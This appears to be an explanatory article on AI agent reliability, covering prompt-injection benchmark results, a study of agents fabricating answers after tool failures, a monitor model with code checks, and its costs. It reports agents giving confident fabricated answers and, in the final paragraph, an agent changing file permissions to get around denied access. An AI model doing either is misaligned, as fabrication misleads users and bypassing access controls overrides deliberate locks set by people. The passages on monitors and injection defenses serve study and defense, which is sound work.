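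Newer models resist prompt injection better. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best score up to then on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 later beat it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, after 15 attempts, 5.5% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, 2.6% against Mythos 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. Anthropic and OpenAI report further progress with Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

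Anthropic tested agents that use a web browser in 129 scenarios, and no attack on Opus 5 succeeded when extra software protected the model. One layer of this software scans incoming text for hidden instructions before the model reads it, and another blocks dangerous actions. Without these layers, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.93% against the smaller Sonnet 5.

It is hard to say which company's models are safest. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents and found that the developers test different things. For example, Anthropic used Gray Swan's attacks and its browser scenarios, while OpenAI used an internal test of connections to other services.

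These scores measure whether a model follows planted commands, but a model that never does so can still accept a wrong number as true. A scanner for hidden instructions would probably not stop "Discount table not found", because the message is an ordinary tool's mistake and contains no instruction. The layer that blocks dangerous actions could stop the agent from overwriting the discounts, whether the agent was following a planted command or relying on a mistaken message.

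### Nine kinds of tool failure

Kaynar and colleagues' study describes most fully what happens when agents believe bad data. Each task had a known correct answer and a second way to reach it without the faulty tool call.

The harness introduced one of nine faults when the agent made a particular call. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases were temporary, and each retry had a 50% chance of success. The other six faults persisted, so a tool that had returned half the rows of a table, for instance, would return incomplete data again.

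Claude Opus 5.5 compared each final answer with the correct one. An answer counted as a fabrication if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if the agent admitted it had no result or gave none. These are the results for 2,100 runs with a fault, 525 per agent, starting with the agent that fabricated least:

| Agent | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
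| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was right almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but when it failed, it was much more likely to give a confident wrong answer, a difference that success rates alone don't show.

The kind of fault mattered too:

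| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command failed | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
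| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The figure for incomplete data is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the call returned a single row.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the fault than on the model. This holds in their data, but the fault accounted for only 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model for 3.8%, so most of the variation came from something else, such as the task or chance.

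A follow-up test gives better evidence that the content of the result matters, because the researchers interrupted the same call in the same 27 tasks and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after incomplete data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a refusal. For DeepSeek-V4 the rate fell from 25% with incomplete data to zero with a refusal, but for Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 37% to 33%.

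### Accepting bad data at first contact

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that kept retrying a visibly failing call fabricated answers less often, even though each failed retry adds an error to the context and uses up a step. With faults that never went away, agents that retried three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once.

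The usual cause of fabrication has been called silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts a bad result the first time it sees it and builds its answer on it. In the runs studied, agents rarely repeated a call that had returned incomplete or garbled data, and 27.8% of the runs with at most one repeat ended in a fabrication.

The comparison of retries doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication. Incomplete data never looks like a failure, so the runs with incomplete data all fall in the group with few retries and raise that group's fabrication rate. When a tool plainly refused access, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. An agent that moves on may also have doubted the data and used the second route, rather than accepting what it was given. Some agents seem to have done this, since most runs with bad data and at most one repeat did not end in a fabrication.

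Instructing agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value reduced fabricated answers from 17.3% of runs to 13.7%. The instruction helped only when the agent detected that something was missing. After a permission error, the rate fell from 15% to 6%, but after incomplete data it was 40% with the instruction and 38% without it. An agent that doesn't detect that half a table is missing will sum the rest without treating the total as made up.

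*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports a much larger gain, with a prompt that cut dishonest answers by a factor of about ten. In its tests, the tool returned nothing usable and the agent had no other way to get the value, so admitting failure was always right. Even in these tests, the biggest influence on honesty was whether the tool signaled its failure. The prompt also makes the model output a flag that the harness can read. None of the nine agent frameworks the study examined specified what the model should do when a tool fails.

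### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to monitor the agent. It is stronger than any of the four agents. After an error appears, the monitor reviews every step and can add advice to the agent's next turn, up to five times per run. They instructed it to allow one or two retries after a temporary fault and none after a refusal. If data is incomplete or garbled, the monitor should allow one retry, and the agent should then treat the data as unavailable.

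When the agent submits its answer, the harness runs a series of checks, most of them ordinary code:

1. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved.
2. Otherwise, the code looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and rejects the answer if none of them appears.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the harness asks the agent to restate its result.
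4. If the answer passes, a language model checks only whether it addresses the question that the user asked.

The recalculation comes first because a correct total often doesn't appear in any tool result. If three orders are worth $20, $30 and $50, the total is $100, but searching the rows for "100" would find nothing. A rejected answer goes back to the agent with an explanation, and the agent can revise it once.

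| Outcome | No monitor | Full monitor | Monitor without the last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Fabrication | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 33.0% | 31.9% |
| Fabrication after incomplete data | 38.3% | 32.1% | 40.7% |

The two Llama agents gained the most, with correct answers rising from 19% to 39% and from 33% to 55%. A stronger model was advising them, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from checking and how much from good advice. A test with the code checks alone, or with a monitor no stronger than the agent, would help separate the two.

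With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's fabricated answers fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its correct answers also fell by 5.7 points, so its honest failures rose by 12.6 points. That would be an improvement for an agent that reports a company's revenue, but perhaps not for one that suggests restaurants.

The monitor did least about incomplete data, the fault that caused the most fabrications. It runs only after an error appears, and in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault it never acted. The final checks missed many of the rest because they compare the answer with what the tool returned. For the agent that received half the sales table, the checking code would add up the same half, get the same $32,000 and approve the answer.

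### What a check has to compare

Checking an answer against the tool results can show that the agent invented a number or added wrongly. To find out whether the tool result itself is wrong, the agent needs something else to compare it with:

| What the agent can use | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An independent source | Compare the shipping weight with the product page | Both got their data from the same faulty database |
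| A property that any correct result must have | A discounted price can't be higher than the full price | The wrong result has the property too |
| A second reading of the world state | Run one pricing test by itself | The tool makes the same mistake again |

The test in the second row would miss the shop's new bug, since customers who aren't members pay the full price and nobody pays more than that. A stronger property would catch it, such as that a customer entitled to 10% off pays 90% of the full price. But the agent can only test what it knows about the right answer, and here it had misunderstood who was entitled to the discount.

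When an agent checks a tool's result, it should use a different method, such as querying a database for its row count instead of fetching the rows again, because a tool with a lasting fault will give the same wrong result.

Sometimes the agent has nothing to compare a tool result with, as with the courier's rates in the shipping example. It can still name the source in its answer so that the user has a chance to notice a problem. When the assistant has to proceed on a guess about instructions in a tool result, OpenAI wants it to state the assumption prominently in its final answer. Doing the same for a fact the agent couldn't check would be reasonable. If the next step can't be undone, the agent should ask first.

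An agent that detects a fault may also still lack what it needs to finish the task. In Kraishan's experiments, agents noticed a missing tool about as often as other explicit errors, but it was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery. Agents with a missing tool reached the same final state as a fault-free run in 39.9% of trials, whereas two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time.

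### The price of distrust

Kaynar and colleagues' monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run to review the agent's steps, while the agent itself took about 11 steps. The monitor therefore increased the number of calls by more than half, using a more expensive model, and any call the agent has to wait for adds delay. The checks on the final answer add at most one call. A harness could check every final answer in code and save the step-by-step review for tasks where a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

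False alarms can do more harm than the extra calls. In an early version of the monitor, a language model judged whether each final answer was a fabrication. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 of correct ones. The model had no way to verify the answers, so the researchers moved most of the work to code. The code also rejected some correct answers, for example when the recalculation misread tasks that asked for a converted total. Letting the agent resubmit limits the damage, but an agent that trusts its monitor too much might replace a right answer with a wrong one.

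An agent that distrusts tool results may also ignore good advice in them. Guidance at the end of a tool result helped some of Woo and colleagues' models correct faulty arguments, and a model that disregarded every instruction from a tool would presumably lose that gain. OpenAI's distinction between low-risk and high-risk instructions avoids most of the problem. The agent can follow an error message's suggestion to reread a file, because rereading does no harm even if the suggestion is wrong. But following a bad suggestion to overwrite a table or repeat a payment may do permanent damage.

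TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends enforcing such limits outside the model. The application should check every tool call against the user's permissions, and a person should approve payments, data exports, destructive operations, and any use of credentials or change in access.

Kaynar and colleagues normally stopped their agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted this restriction on the tasks where the agent was denied access to a file, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The denial in the experiment was a fault to work around, but in an office someone may have locked the file on purpose, and the agent would see the same error message.
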